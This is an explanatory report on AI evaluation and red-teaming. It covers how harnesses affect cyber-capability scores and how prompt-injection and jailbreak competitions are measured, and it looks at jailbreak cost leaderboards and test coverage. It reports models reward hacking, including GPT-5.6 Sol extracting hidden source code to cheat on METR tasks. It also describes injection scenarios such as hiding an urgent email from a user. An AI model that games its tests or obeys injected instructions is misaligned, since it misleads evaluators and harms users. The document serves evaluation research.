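A later study, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of the harness from that of the model. It ran three Claude models from 2024 and 2025 in four harnesses on 17 tasks. The organisers of a new university contest wrote the tasks for it, so the models couldn't have memorised published solutions.

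| Harness | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proprietary hacking agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| NYU's agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cybench's agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Sonnet 4.5 solved four times as many tasks with the best harness as with the worst, while Haiku 3.5 did equally well with three of the four. A weak model can't do much with good tools, as Glazunov and Brand had also noticed. Evaluators who reuse a harness that was adequate for last year's model may therefore badly underrate this year's.

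The two best harnesses were close, however. The proprietary agent beat Claude Code, the developer's own product, by only one task with Sonnet 4.5 and two with Opus 4.1.

METR (2026) found something similar when it tested the common criticism that it underrates models by running them in its own general-purpose harnesses. It compared those harnesses with Claude Code for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and with Codex, OpenAI's coding product, for GPT-5. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead of METR's harnesses in 50.7 per cent of the samples and Codex in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

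In this test, any knowledge of their own models that the developers had built into their public products gave no visible advantage. METR's setup for running the two products was a little rough, though, and OpenAI's specialised GPT-5-Codex model might have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did. Companies may also have stronger private harnesses.

These results are fairly consistent with each other if most of the elicitation gap is between poor harnesses and competent ones. CyberSecEval 2 and the original InterCode harness were poor by later standards, so almost any serious team could get better results. Competent teams seem to get similar results whether or not they built the model. If so, having a competent team test the model matters more than having an outside team do it.

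The gap between in-house and outside teams may also shrink as they share methods. OpenAI now gives outside evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex.

### Budgets

Developers have a clearer advantage in computing budgets, because they own or rent large amounts of computing and don't pay retail prices for their own models. The UK institute's gain came from raising its token budget tenfold with the same testers, and an outsider who stopped at the smaller budget would have missed it.

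Evaluators sometimes choose test conditions that they know will lower a model's score. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the UK institute uses a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of hacking tests. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but without the token limit, recent models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

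This is a sensible way to compare models over time, but the fixed budget limit probably understates newer models' abilities more than older models'. AISI found that newer models gain disproportionately from larger budgets.

### Scores that were too high

A test result can't be treated as a lower bound on what a model can do if some of the successes weren't real. For example, reward hacking roughly doubled METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4.

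A newer case is more extreme. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than it had found in any other public model on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got three very different time horizons depending on how it treated the cheating:

- 11.3 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard method.
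- 71 hours if it discarded them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- More than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

The lowest estimate may well be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it without cheating. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research weren't significantly beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test results supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

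Finding cheating takes a lot of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. Software and people flag the suspicious ones, and several reviewers decide what to do about them. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A contest that awards points for any correct flag has no such review, so an agent can win by finding an unintended shortcut instead of solving the puzzle. That may be fine in a sport, but the organiser of an elicitation bounty would need to review the winning runs before drawing conclusions from them.

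### AI in the contests of 2026

AI agents have become common in hacking contests, but their use there mostly doesn't show whether outside teams find capabilities that in-house tests miss. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 54 teams registered 93 agent accounts for Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark in 2026. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had agents. Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused those high rankings, and strong teams may simply adopt new tools sooner.

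Hack The Box had run a better comparison, the NeuroGrid contest, in November 2025. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 teams running AI agents attempted at least one of the 36 tasks. The AI teams solved tasks at 3.2 times the human rate overall and 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent. The best human team solved all 36 tasks and the best AI team solved 32. People supervised the agents, so the results show what people and models achieved together. Models have also improved a lot since then.

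Some contests come closer to an elicitation bounty. Shellphish's *iCTF 2026 Slides* describe a March 2026 student contest that, for the first time, included tasks for AI agents, which the students built and uploaded. In August, the SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) announced the results of a contest to build agents that respond to computer break-ins. Ninety working professionals completed 1,775 evaluations of 123 entries, or about 14 per entry. Expert judging on this scale could extend elicitation bounties to work that has no single right answer, though experts in most fields could not spare that much time.

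Large gains followed the largest investments. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, teams' automated systems found 37 per cent of the planted flaws in the August 2024 semifinal and 86 per cent in the final a year later. The available models also improved during that year, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from the teams' own work.

Developers can also use these events to test their models on tasks they didn't write, as Anthropic does in hacking competitions. But not every contest allows AI. The 2026 final of LakeCTF, held at the Swiss university EPFL (2026), banned language models.

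### Whether to connect the tests to the internet

Better elicitation can also make a test more dangerous. In July 2026, capability tests of several companies' models harmed outsiders' computer systems. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes the argument that followed. For a generation, security researchers have studied dangerous software in isolation from the internet, but some now think that isolating an AI model gives a misleading picture of what it can do.

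Dan Lahav runs Irregular, the testing firm whose misconfigured environments were behind some of the accidents. He thinks certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, so that testers can see how they behave under conditions close to the real threat. But a model with internet access can reach real victims, and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, of the security company SentinelOne, thinks there may already be some nobody knows about.

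Lahav is right that isolation can lower a score. In one task from the study by Tang and colleagues, the agent used up its budget trying to start a graphical program on a machine without a display, and a firewall blocked a file it needed. A person then supplied the file and a few hints, and the agent solved the task. An evaluator who saw only the first result might have concluded that the puzzle was too hard for the model.

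That case also suggests a safer remedy than open internet access. The agent needed one ordinary file, which the testers could have put inside the isolated environment beforehand. Testers can often copy the websites, software and data a task requires, though a copy costs more to build and will always leave something out. It seems reasonable to try this first, and reserve live access for questions that can't be answered with a copy and for teams that can watch the model closely. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI plans to alert its safety staff within 30 minutes to worrying behaviour by its most capable unreleased models, but a fast agent can do a lot of damage in that time. The organisers of an open contest with hundreds of amateur entrants would find it even harder to keep watch.

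### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies gave a developer's staff and a group of outsiders the same model, tasks and budget. A proper experiment would recruit several teams each of developers' staff, professional evaluators and members of the public. One team of each kind wouldn't be enough, because the gap between Palisade's two agents was as large as any gap between its worse agent and an outsider's.

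Every team would get the same model version, practice tasks and number of working hours. Each would hand its harness to a neutral organisation, which would run every harness on hidden tasks at several token budgets. Reviewers who didn't know which team had built which harness would remove the successes that came from cheating.

The experiment would need many more tasks than Palisade's first contest had. If in-house harnesses solve 60 per cent of tasks and outside ones solve 70 per cent, each side would need about 350 tasks to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Fewer would be enough if both sides attempted the same tasks.

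The average score could also hide capabilities that only one group found. Suppose in-house teams and outsiders each solve 60 of 100 tasks, with only 45 in common. Their scores are equal, but the outsiders have found 15 things the model can do that the in-house teams missed.

Hidden tasks alone can't show how often a team misses an ability the model has, because nobody knows in advance what the model can do. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains that measuring this requires a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the ability. The organisers could train an unusual but harmless skill into one copy of a model and leave it out of another, without telling the teams which was which. They could then count how often each team found the skill in the first copy and how often it wrongly reported the skill in the second. Each repeat would have to start from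 scratch with a different operator, because prompts within a single session aren't independent tests.

Companies would understandably hesitate to give outsiders an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. They could run the experiment on an older model instead, with ordinary software tasks in place of hacking or biology. The result might not fully apply to the newest models, but the experiment would reveal few company secrets.

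## What attack competitions have found and what their rates measure

In public competitions, thousands of people have attacked the same models on the same tasks. These competitions test how well a model resists manipulation, rather than what it can do at its best. The largest ones target *agents*, which are models connected to tools that let them send email, edit files or buy things. Organisers have to make several choices before they can calculate a success rate.

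### The 2025 agent competition

Almost 2,000 people took part in Gray Swan's agent challenge in March and April 2025 and made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Zou, Lin and colleagues published the results that July in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the model a job and some rules. In one, a shopping assistant had information showing that its customer was 14 years old, and the participant tried to get it to buy a gun. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to produce every target behaviour at least once.

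Dividing the successes by the attempts gives a rate of about 3.4 per cent. Zou and colleagues report an average of 12.7 per cent, apparently because they divide by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. Their average also combines two kinds of attack. The rate was 5.7 per cent when participants typed the attack to the agent directly and 27.1 per cent when they hid it in material the agent would read.

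OpenAI's o3 joined the competition late, when participants had already practised on other models, so Zou and colleagues warn that its rate may be inflated.

The researchers also built a reusable test from the competition. They filtered the 62,000 successful attacks with a stricter AI judge, which suggests that some were marginal, and kept 4,700. They ran these on 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20 to 60 per cent of behaviours. With ten attempts, most models came close to 100 per cent, so either figure alone could mislead a reader about the models.

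### The 2026 competition on hidden instructions

Gray Swan's next large competition on agents dealt only with these hidden instructions, which security researchers call *indirect prompt injection*. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed over three weeks for a $40,000 prize pool. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. There were 41 scenarios, including four from a trial round that the published rates exclude.

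An attack had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. In one scenario, an assistant was checking a user's inbox for urgent messages. The attacker wanted it to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Gray Swan used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action by comparing what it did with the target. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, with a threshold of 7. Gray Swan withheld the attack text from this model, which made it harder for a participant to manipulate the judge as well as the agent. Most scenarios used both judges, but seven used only the program and two used only the language model. Gray Swan based the threshold on earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. A different threshold might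 have changed the rates somewhat.

Each participant saw the models listed alphabetically under a different set of random names, and the first model on the list was the default. This spread the default choice evenly across the models.

Gray Swan also removed duplicates, but only when the same text was used on the same model in the same scenario, so an attack that differed by a single character counted as new.

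### Different measures of the same models

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the competition and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. The size of the difference between them depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% | 17 |
| Attempts that caused the harmful action, concealed or not | About 2% | About 16% | About 8 |
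| Scenarios broken at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 | 2.8 |

By the usual measure, Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5, but part of that gap comes from the concealment rule. When an attack got Opus 4.5 to act, its reply met the remaining criteria only about 24 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for Gemini. This difference helps users who read the reply, but not if the attack has already taken their money.

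Opus 4.5 looks even worse when measured by the number of scenarios broken. Participants broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5 per cent chance of success, they would have been expected to break about 30, so either the model's weaknesses or the participants' effort, and probably both, were concentrated in a few scenarios. The scenario count can also only rise as people make more attempts, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

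The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The successes were 12.8 per cent of those submissions and 3.2 per cent of all attempts.

These figures don't measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action would count as a success, whereas a real attacker often has to guess. Gray Swan also asked for the developers' surrounding filters to be switched off, and most models ran without extended reasoning. But participants had only one turn to manipulate the agent, and a real attacker might have several.

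### A competition among about fifty people

Participants in the three-week public competition chose their own targets and how long to keep going. The 50 most active, 11 per cent of the total, accounted for about 88 per cent of both the attempts and the successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with 80 each for the other participants. The results therefore mostly measure what those 50 people could do in the time available.

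One person's idea could also affect many of the results. The largest family of nearly identical attacks that Dziemian and colleagues found contained 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models, all from one participant. These successes counted separately because the attacks weren't exact duplicates. Successes against two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply when participants discovered widely reusable attacks. With different people in the top 50, these discoveries might have happened earlier, or not at all.

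The published margins of error don't reflect this. For agents that use tools, Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.68 to 4.96, which is about as narrow as 90,000 independent attempts would give. But thousands of attempts by one person, many of them variations on the same idea, provide much less information than the same number from thousands of people.

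The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the exact rates. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of attackers and the success rate. Uneven effort alone is unlikely to explain a seventeenfold difference.

Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that even the more robust models remain vulnerable to a persistent attacker, which seems right. But the steady rise doesn't show that people kept discovering new weaknesses at the same pace. Suppose a participant finds an attack that works once in 30 attempts and spends the rest of the competition rewording it. After 3,000 attempts there will be about 100 successes, all of one kind. To see whether discoveries were slowing, the organisers would need to plot the number of distinct families of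 attack instead.

The number of attempts is also a poor measure of attackers' skill. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses an informal public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed, and warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

### Attacks on robust models work widely

After the competition, Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models. The attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, had a success rate of 0 per cent on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights that attacks transfer more readily from stronger models to weaker ones than the reverse, and Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 with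 an older set of models. This is probably one of the more reliable findings from these competitions.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Another explanation is that only a strong attack can beat a robust model, and strong attacks tend to work on weaker models too, even if the models' defenses have nothing in common. Participants also adapted attacks from one model for use on another, which may have made transfer look more common.

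An attack that had worked once often failed when rerun on the same model. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again in at least half of the reruns, about as often as on some much weaker models. So a single success partly reflects luck, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed to run each attack several times to get more stable rates.

This pattern matters for tests built from old attacks. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks, or 1.6 per cent, came from Opus 4.5, while 344 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A robust model could do very well on such a test just by resisting attacks that had only worked on weaker models.

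### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success rates often can't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. Each rate is an estimate of some underlying probability, such as the chance that a model gives in to a certain kind of attack under certain conditions. They set two requirements for a meaningful comparison:

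1. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. A medical researcher wouldn't compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.
2. Each test must measure its own probability accurately.

A study by Huang and colleagues reported that a new attack method succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests and an established one on 31 per cent. But the new method got 392 tries at each request, while the established one got only one. Even a method with a 1 per cent chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98 per cent of the time. The new method may still have been better, but these figures don't show it.

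Counting attempts differently can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 harmful requests. Model A has a 2 per cent chance of complying with each request on each attempt. Model B has a 50 per cent chance per attempt of complying with each of ten requests and never complies with the other 90.

| Attempts allowed per request | Requests that break model A | Requests that break model B |
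|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

With one attempt, model B looks more than twice as vulnerable as model A. By the sixth attempt A looks more vulnerable, and with 100 attempts the gap is much larger. These measurements are all correct. A company worried about careless users might prefer A, while one worried about a determined attacker would probably prefer B, as long as the ten requests B is weak on weren't the most dangerous ones.

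SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) describes tests of 15 models in which success rates ranged from 2.2 to 64.9 per cent for single-message attacks and from 7.9 to 88.3 per cent for attacks over several messages. The two tests ranked the models in different orders. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* recommends that developers publish both rates, and that any model whose rates differ by more than 15 percentage points be reviewed manually.

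The success rate for a single attempt isn't enough to calculate the rate for repeated attempts, because the chance of success varies between targets. In a separate Gray Swan test that used especially strong attacks, single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten would have succeeded 38 per cent of the time, and at least one of 100 would have succeeded 99 per cent of the time. The actual figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent. The single-attempt rate was about nine times Opus 4.5's rate in the 2026 competition, where most attempts were presumably much weaker.

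The second requirement can fail because of the judge's errors. Suppose that attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. On model A, it correctly labels 90 per cent of the successes but mislabels 30 per cent of the failures as successes. On model B, these figures are 76 and 16 per cent. The measured success rates are then 60 per cent for A and 46 per cent for B, although the models are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the judge's errors separately for each model and each method of attack.

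Test requests can also be less harmful than their labels suggest. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten political requests that another study had treated as harmful. They found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would therefore have looked much less safe than it was.

By these standards, the 2026 competition is a better basis for comparison than success rates collected from different papers, since all the models faced the same rules and judges. But three of the models couldn't process images, so they skipped the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots. Gemini did especially badly in those scenarios, where attackers had a 16.2 per cent success rate against it. It would still have come last if those scenarios were excluded, but by a much smaller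 margin.

Developers' own reports are harder to compare. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 didn't show how success rates changed with repeated attempts, and that Google described Gemini 3's improvement over earlier models without giving absolute rates.

Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exclude from their criticism any work that aims only to show that a failure is possible.

### Results on newer models

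The competition results from March 2026 describe models released in 2025. Gray Swan hoped to provide quarterly updates, but as of August its *Latest News* page listed no results from a later round, and its next very large contest did not open until October.

Newer models have faced a fixed set of attacks instead. TechFeed reports that Gray Swan, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes developed a test with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. It replaced the test based on the 2025 competition, which had become so easy for Claude models that it no longer distinguished between them. Zou and colleagues had presented the earlier test as one of the most challenging of its kind.

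In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best result on the new test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its failure rate as 0.2 per cent with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had rates of 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 20.0 per cent within 15, hardly better than GPT-5.5. The best model from another company, Muse Spark, failed 16.5 per cent of the time within 15 attempts.

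Opus 5 also resisted every attack in a separate set of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In September, the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reported that resistance to hidden instructions had improved again in those models.

This looks like real progress, but it probably overstates how much harder a live crowd would find the newer models to break, because people can adapt to a new defence in a way that a fixed set of attacks can't. Gray Swan also gave each developer the competition attacks on its own models, to help make them more robust. If a developer trained on those attacks, its later models might do better on similar ones without becoming equally resistant to new ones.

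### Automated attackers and the price of a jailbreak

An automated attacker can try the same attacks on every model, which avoids uneven effort. FAR.AI did this with four models in July 2026 and published a leaderboard of what it costs to break their safeguards. The tests involved requests for harmful help, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those from the hidden-instruction competitions.

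In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A computer chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The attacks had to get answers to dangerous requests in five fields: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and hacking.

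Each attack went through three rounds of testing in each field. It had to work on at least half of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 different ones, and finally on at least 75 per cent of the field's full set of 72. Attacks that passed all three rounds counted as universal jailbreaks for that field.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert attacks | Cost per jailbreak by random search |
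|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, the money spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Since an attacker needs only one jailbreak, Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They multiplied the price of an attempt by the expected number of attempts per attack and the number of attacks the attacker would have to try, with a correction for near-copies. They assumed the attacker would try each attack on eight requests, then run the promising ones on about 100 to check their reliability. The estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the field.

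Neither estimate applies to biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak in any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that extracted harmful information in every field. This claim is too strong by the technical report's standard for a universal jailbreak.

The $14,200 figure comes from a statistical rule. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would succeed. An attacker would therefore expect to try more than 330 before one succeeded. Timm and colleagues converted this into dollars, so nobody has broken either model for $14,200. The figure assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools and chooses attacks from its collection at random.

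The expert set was only half as large as the random one, so the red-teamer's advantage was greater in percentage terms than in raw counts. Against Grok, 77 per cent of the expert attacks became universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46 and 1.8 per cent. Both approaches did best on the same combinations of model and field, and Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise improved attacks on known weak points without revealing different ones. But the expert had to use the same 67 building blocks as the computer, so this was a poor test of whether people can find something new.

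FAR.AI's AI judge missed 23.6 per cent of the successes that human reviewers identified in a sample of responses. It missed similar shares for Gemini and an earlier version of Grok, so judge error probably doesn't explain the difference between those two. Reviewers confirmed no successes for the Claude and GPT models in the sample, so there is no estimate of the judge's miss rate for those models. The judge would have to miss nearly all of their successes to overturn the main result, which seems unlikely.

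The leaderboard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. People adapt their attacks naturally, and more advanced automated attackers can too. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum, and passing it shows that a model can resist a broad collection of known, fixed attacks.

Rankings can also change quickly. F5, which sells security products, ranks the newer Grok 4.7 High third in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5 uses a different test, so its ranking doesn't show that FAR.AI was wrong about Grok 4.5 or that xAI has fixed the problems FAR.AI found.

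The 2026 competition paid $40,000 for 8,648 successes, or $4.63 each, compared with FAR.AI's price of $58 for a universal jailbreak. These prices are hard to compare because a success in the competition needed to work only once, in one scenario, while a universal jailbreak had to work on at least 54 of 72 requests. Neither price includes the organisers' salaries.

Automated attackers are better suited to measurement because they can repeat the same attempts on every new model and record all of them, but people still seem better at finding the attacks that go into the collection. Evidence that an automated method finds as much as a crowd is therefore more important than evidence that it can make more attempts. Anthropic has said that its own automated method does find as much.

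### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody has published a controlled comparison of a crowd, a contractor and an in-house team attacking the same safeguards. Such a comparison could follow the same plan as a fair test of elicitation, with the same filters and definition of success for all three groups, but attacks raise further problems.

In-house staff usually know how the safeguards work, unlike members of the public, so a win for the in-house team might show only that it had this information. To compare the groups' skill, the organiser could give them all the same information. The organiser could then repeat the exercise with each group's usual access to compare the arrangements companies actually use.

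The organiser would also have to decide what counts as equal effort. Suppose a contractor assigns 20 people for two 40-hour weeks, a total of 1,600 hours. A crowd of 500 could match that if each person worked a little over three hours. But at $100 an hour the contractor would cost $160,000, four times the prize pool of the 2026 competition. The results should therefore include one comparison at equal hours and another at equal cost, counting salaries, computing and judging.

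Participants shouldn't choose all their own targets. The organiser could assign models and scenarios at random, with a fixed number of attempts on each, and leave free exploration for a separate stage. The assigned attempts would give comparable success rates, and the free stage would show what people find when they choose what to try.

Every attempt would go to the judges, whether or not the participant thought it had worked. Human reviewers would check a sample of apparent successes and failures from each group, without knowing which group had made each attack. They would then rerun the successes several times and sort near-copies into families. The prizes should reward new families as well as reliability.

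The results should show how many families each group found, how many only that group found, and the success rates at several numbers of attempts. The margins of error would have to treat people and teams, rather than individual attempts, as the independent units. Otherwise, fifty prolific participants might make a difference between groups look far more certain than it is.

Gray Swan could probably organise much of this, since it already runs public contests and private ones with vetted testers. The developers would have to enter their own staff and agree in advance to publish the results, because a company whose team did badly would otherwise have little reason to publish.

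## How to search the whole range of a model's behaviour

Competition entrants mostly test where they expect to win, so they can leave large areas of a model's behaviour untested. To search those areas deliberately, testers need a list of what there is to search. *Coverage* is the share of that list that testing has reached, so a coverage figure depends on the list used.

### How big the range is

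Testing "everything" a model does might mean testing every subject it can discuss, every kind of behaviour it can show, every way of asking, every language, every tool or every condition of use. The grid below is an invented example that divides each of these very coarsely.

| Dimension | Examples | Categories | Cells so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Medicine, hacking, elections | 20 | 20 |
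| Kind of behaviour | Harmful help, deception, actions nobody requested | 5 | 100 |
| Way of asking | Plain question, role play, long conversation | 10 | 1,000 |
| Language | English, Hindi, Swahili | 10 | 10,000 |
| Tools | None, web search, email, code | 4 | 40,000 |
| Condition of use | Private user, company product, unsupervised agent | 3 | 120,000 |

Even the 1.8 million attempts in Gray Swan's 2025 agent competition would average less than one per cell of this grid for each of the 22 models. So testers sample some cells and assume the neighbouring ones are similar. If a model refuses a request in Spanish and Italian, it will probably refuse it in Portuguese too.

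The coverage figure also depends on how finely the list is divided. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents an automated attacker that works through a published list of ways to construct a hidden instruction. Against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, its successful attacks used all 6 classes on the list, 31 of the 34 techniques and 78 of the 132 sub-techniques, so the same attacks give a coverage of 100, 91 or 59 per cent. Capability tests have the same problem. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) sorts evaluations into 91 subskills and notes that a field can look well covered when most of its studies test a single subskill.

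Researchers also disagree about whether a cell counts as reached as soon as a test lands there or only if the model fails the test. Under the second rule, a perfectly safe model would have zero coverage however hard people had tried to break it. Damianakis and Psounis use that rule, and their attacker's coverage fell from 31 techniques on Qwen to 9 on Claude Haiku 5.5, which resisted nearly everything in a smaller test. A reader who sees "90 per cent coverage" needs to know which rule the tester used.

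### Dividing a written list among testers

The simplest method is to write a *taxonomy*, a structured list of harms or abilities, and assign each part to somebody. *STAR* (2024) describes a version for human testers. The organisers split a content policy into parameters, and a program fills in a template with a different combination for every attempt. In a trial on hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions could name a group by race, by gender or by both. Without such instructions, testers would probably choose the stereotypes they knew best. With two rules, six racial labels and three gender labels, for example, 36 combinations would name both race and gender, and 360 attempts could cover each of them ten times.

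Each extra parameter gives the tester more to keep in mind, which limits how fine the division can be. Assigned testing also misses anything left off the list. The practitioners interviewed in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) often neglected the context in which people would use a model and left open who would be harmed, which suggests what such lists tend to omit. They tested single messages more often than conversations, though conversations can expose failures that single messages miss.

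The wording of red-teaming instructions matters too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran an experiment. They took five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI, and had a model rewrite each set nine ways, naming one of three fields of harm at one of three levels of detail. An AI attacker used the 45 versions to make 22,500 attacks on five models.

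Changing the field of harm typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as the factor of 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 per cent when they didn't. On GLM-5.2, a well-guarded model, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions named only the general field and 5.3 per cent when they named a specific and very serious harm, probably because explicit requests triggered refusals. An organiser who gave only the general instruction might never have learned how the model handled the worst case.

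Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". That seems right, although their experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different harms they exposed. The attackers were AI models, and human testers might respond differently to the same wording. The effect of worked examples is less certain than the other findings because it is based on a comparison of only five original texts.

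A single AI judge scored all the attacks. If such a judge fails to recognise insults aimed at one group, that group's row of the grid will look safe no matter how many attempts are assigned to it. Human judges have blind spots too. Most of the interviewed practitioners trusted human evaluation above other methods, but overlooked how much it matters who the evaluators are.

### Keeping the worst example in each cell

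*Quality-diversity search* automates the work of filling the grid. An ordinary automated attacker looks for the single most effective attack, whereas this method keeps the strongest example it has found in every cell. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, used it to map where models fail:

1. They drew a grid of 25 by 25 cells. One axis measured how indirectly a prompt made its request, and the other how much authority it claimed.
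2. A model placed each of 100 starting prompts in a cell, and the program sent the prompts to the target.
3. Two AI judges scored each reply from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm. The highest of the ten became the prompt's score.
4. The program picked a stored prompt at random, altered it and tested the new version. It kept the new prompt if this landed in an empty cell or scored higher than the prompt already there.
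5. It repeated the fourth step 15,000 times.

A cell counted as a failure if its score was above 0.5. The three main targets were models from 2024 and 2025.

| Target | Cells filled, of 625 | Cells with a failure | Highest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

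These maps can show how a model's failures are distributed, which a success rate can't. Llama-3-8B failed almost everywhere, whereas GPT-OSS-20B's failures were patchy, and a small change in the prompt could turn a safe reply into a harmful one. Testing a few cells is therefore an unreliable way to judge the neighbouring ones.

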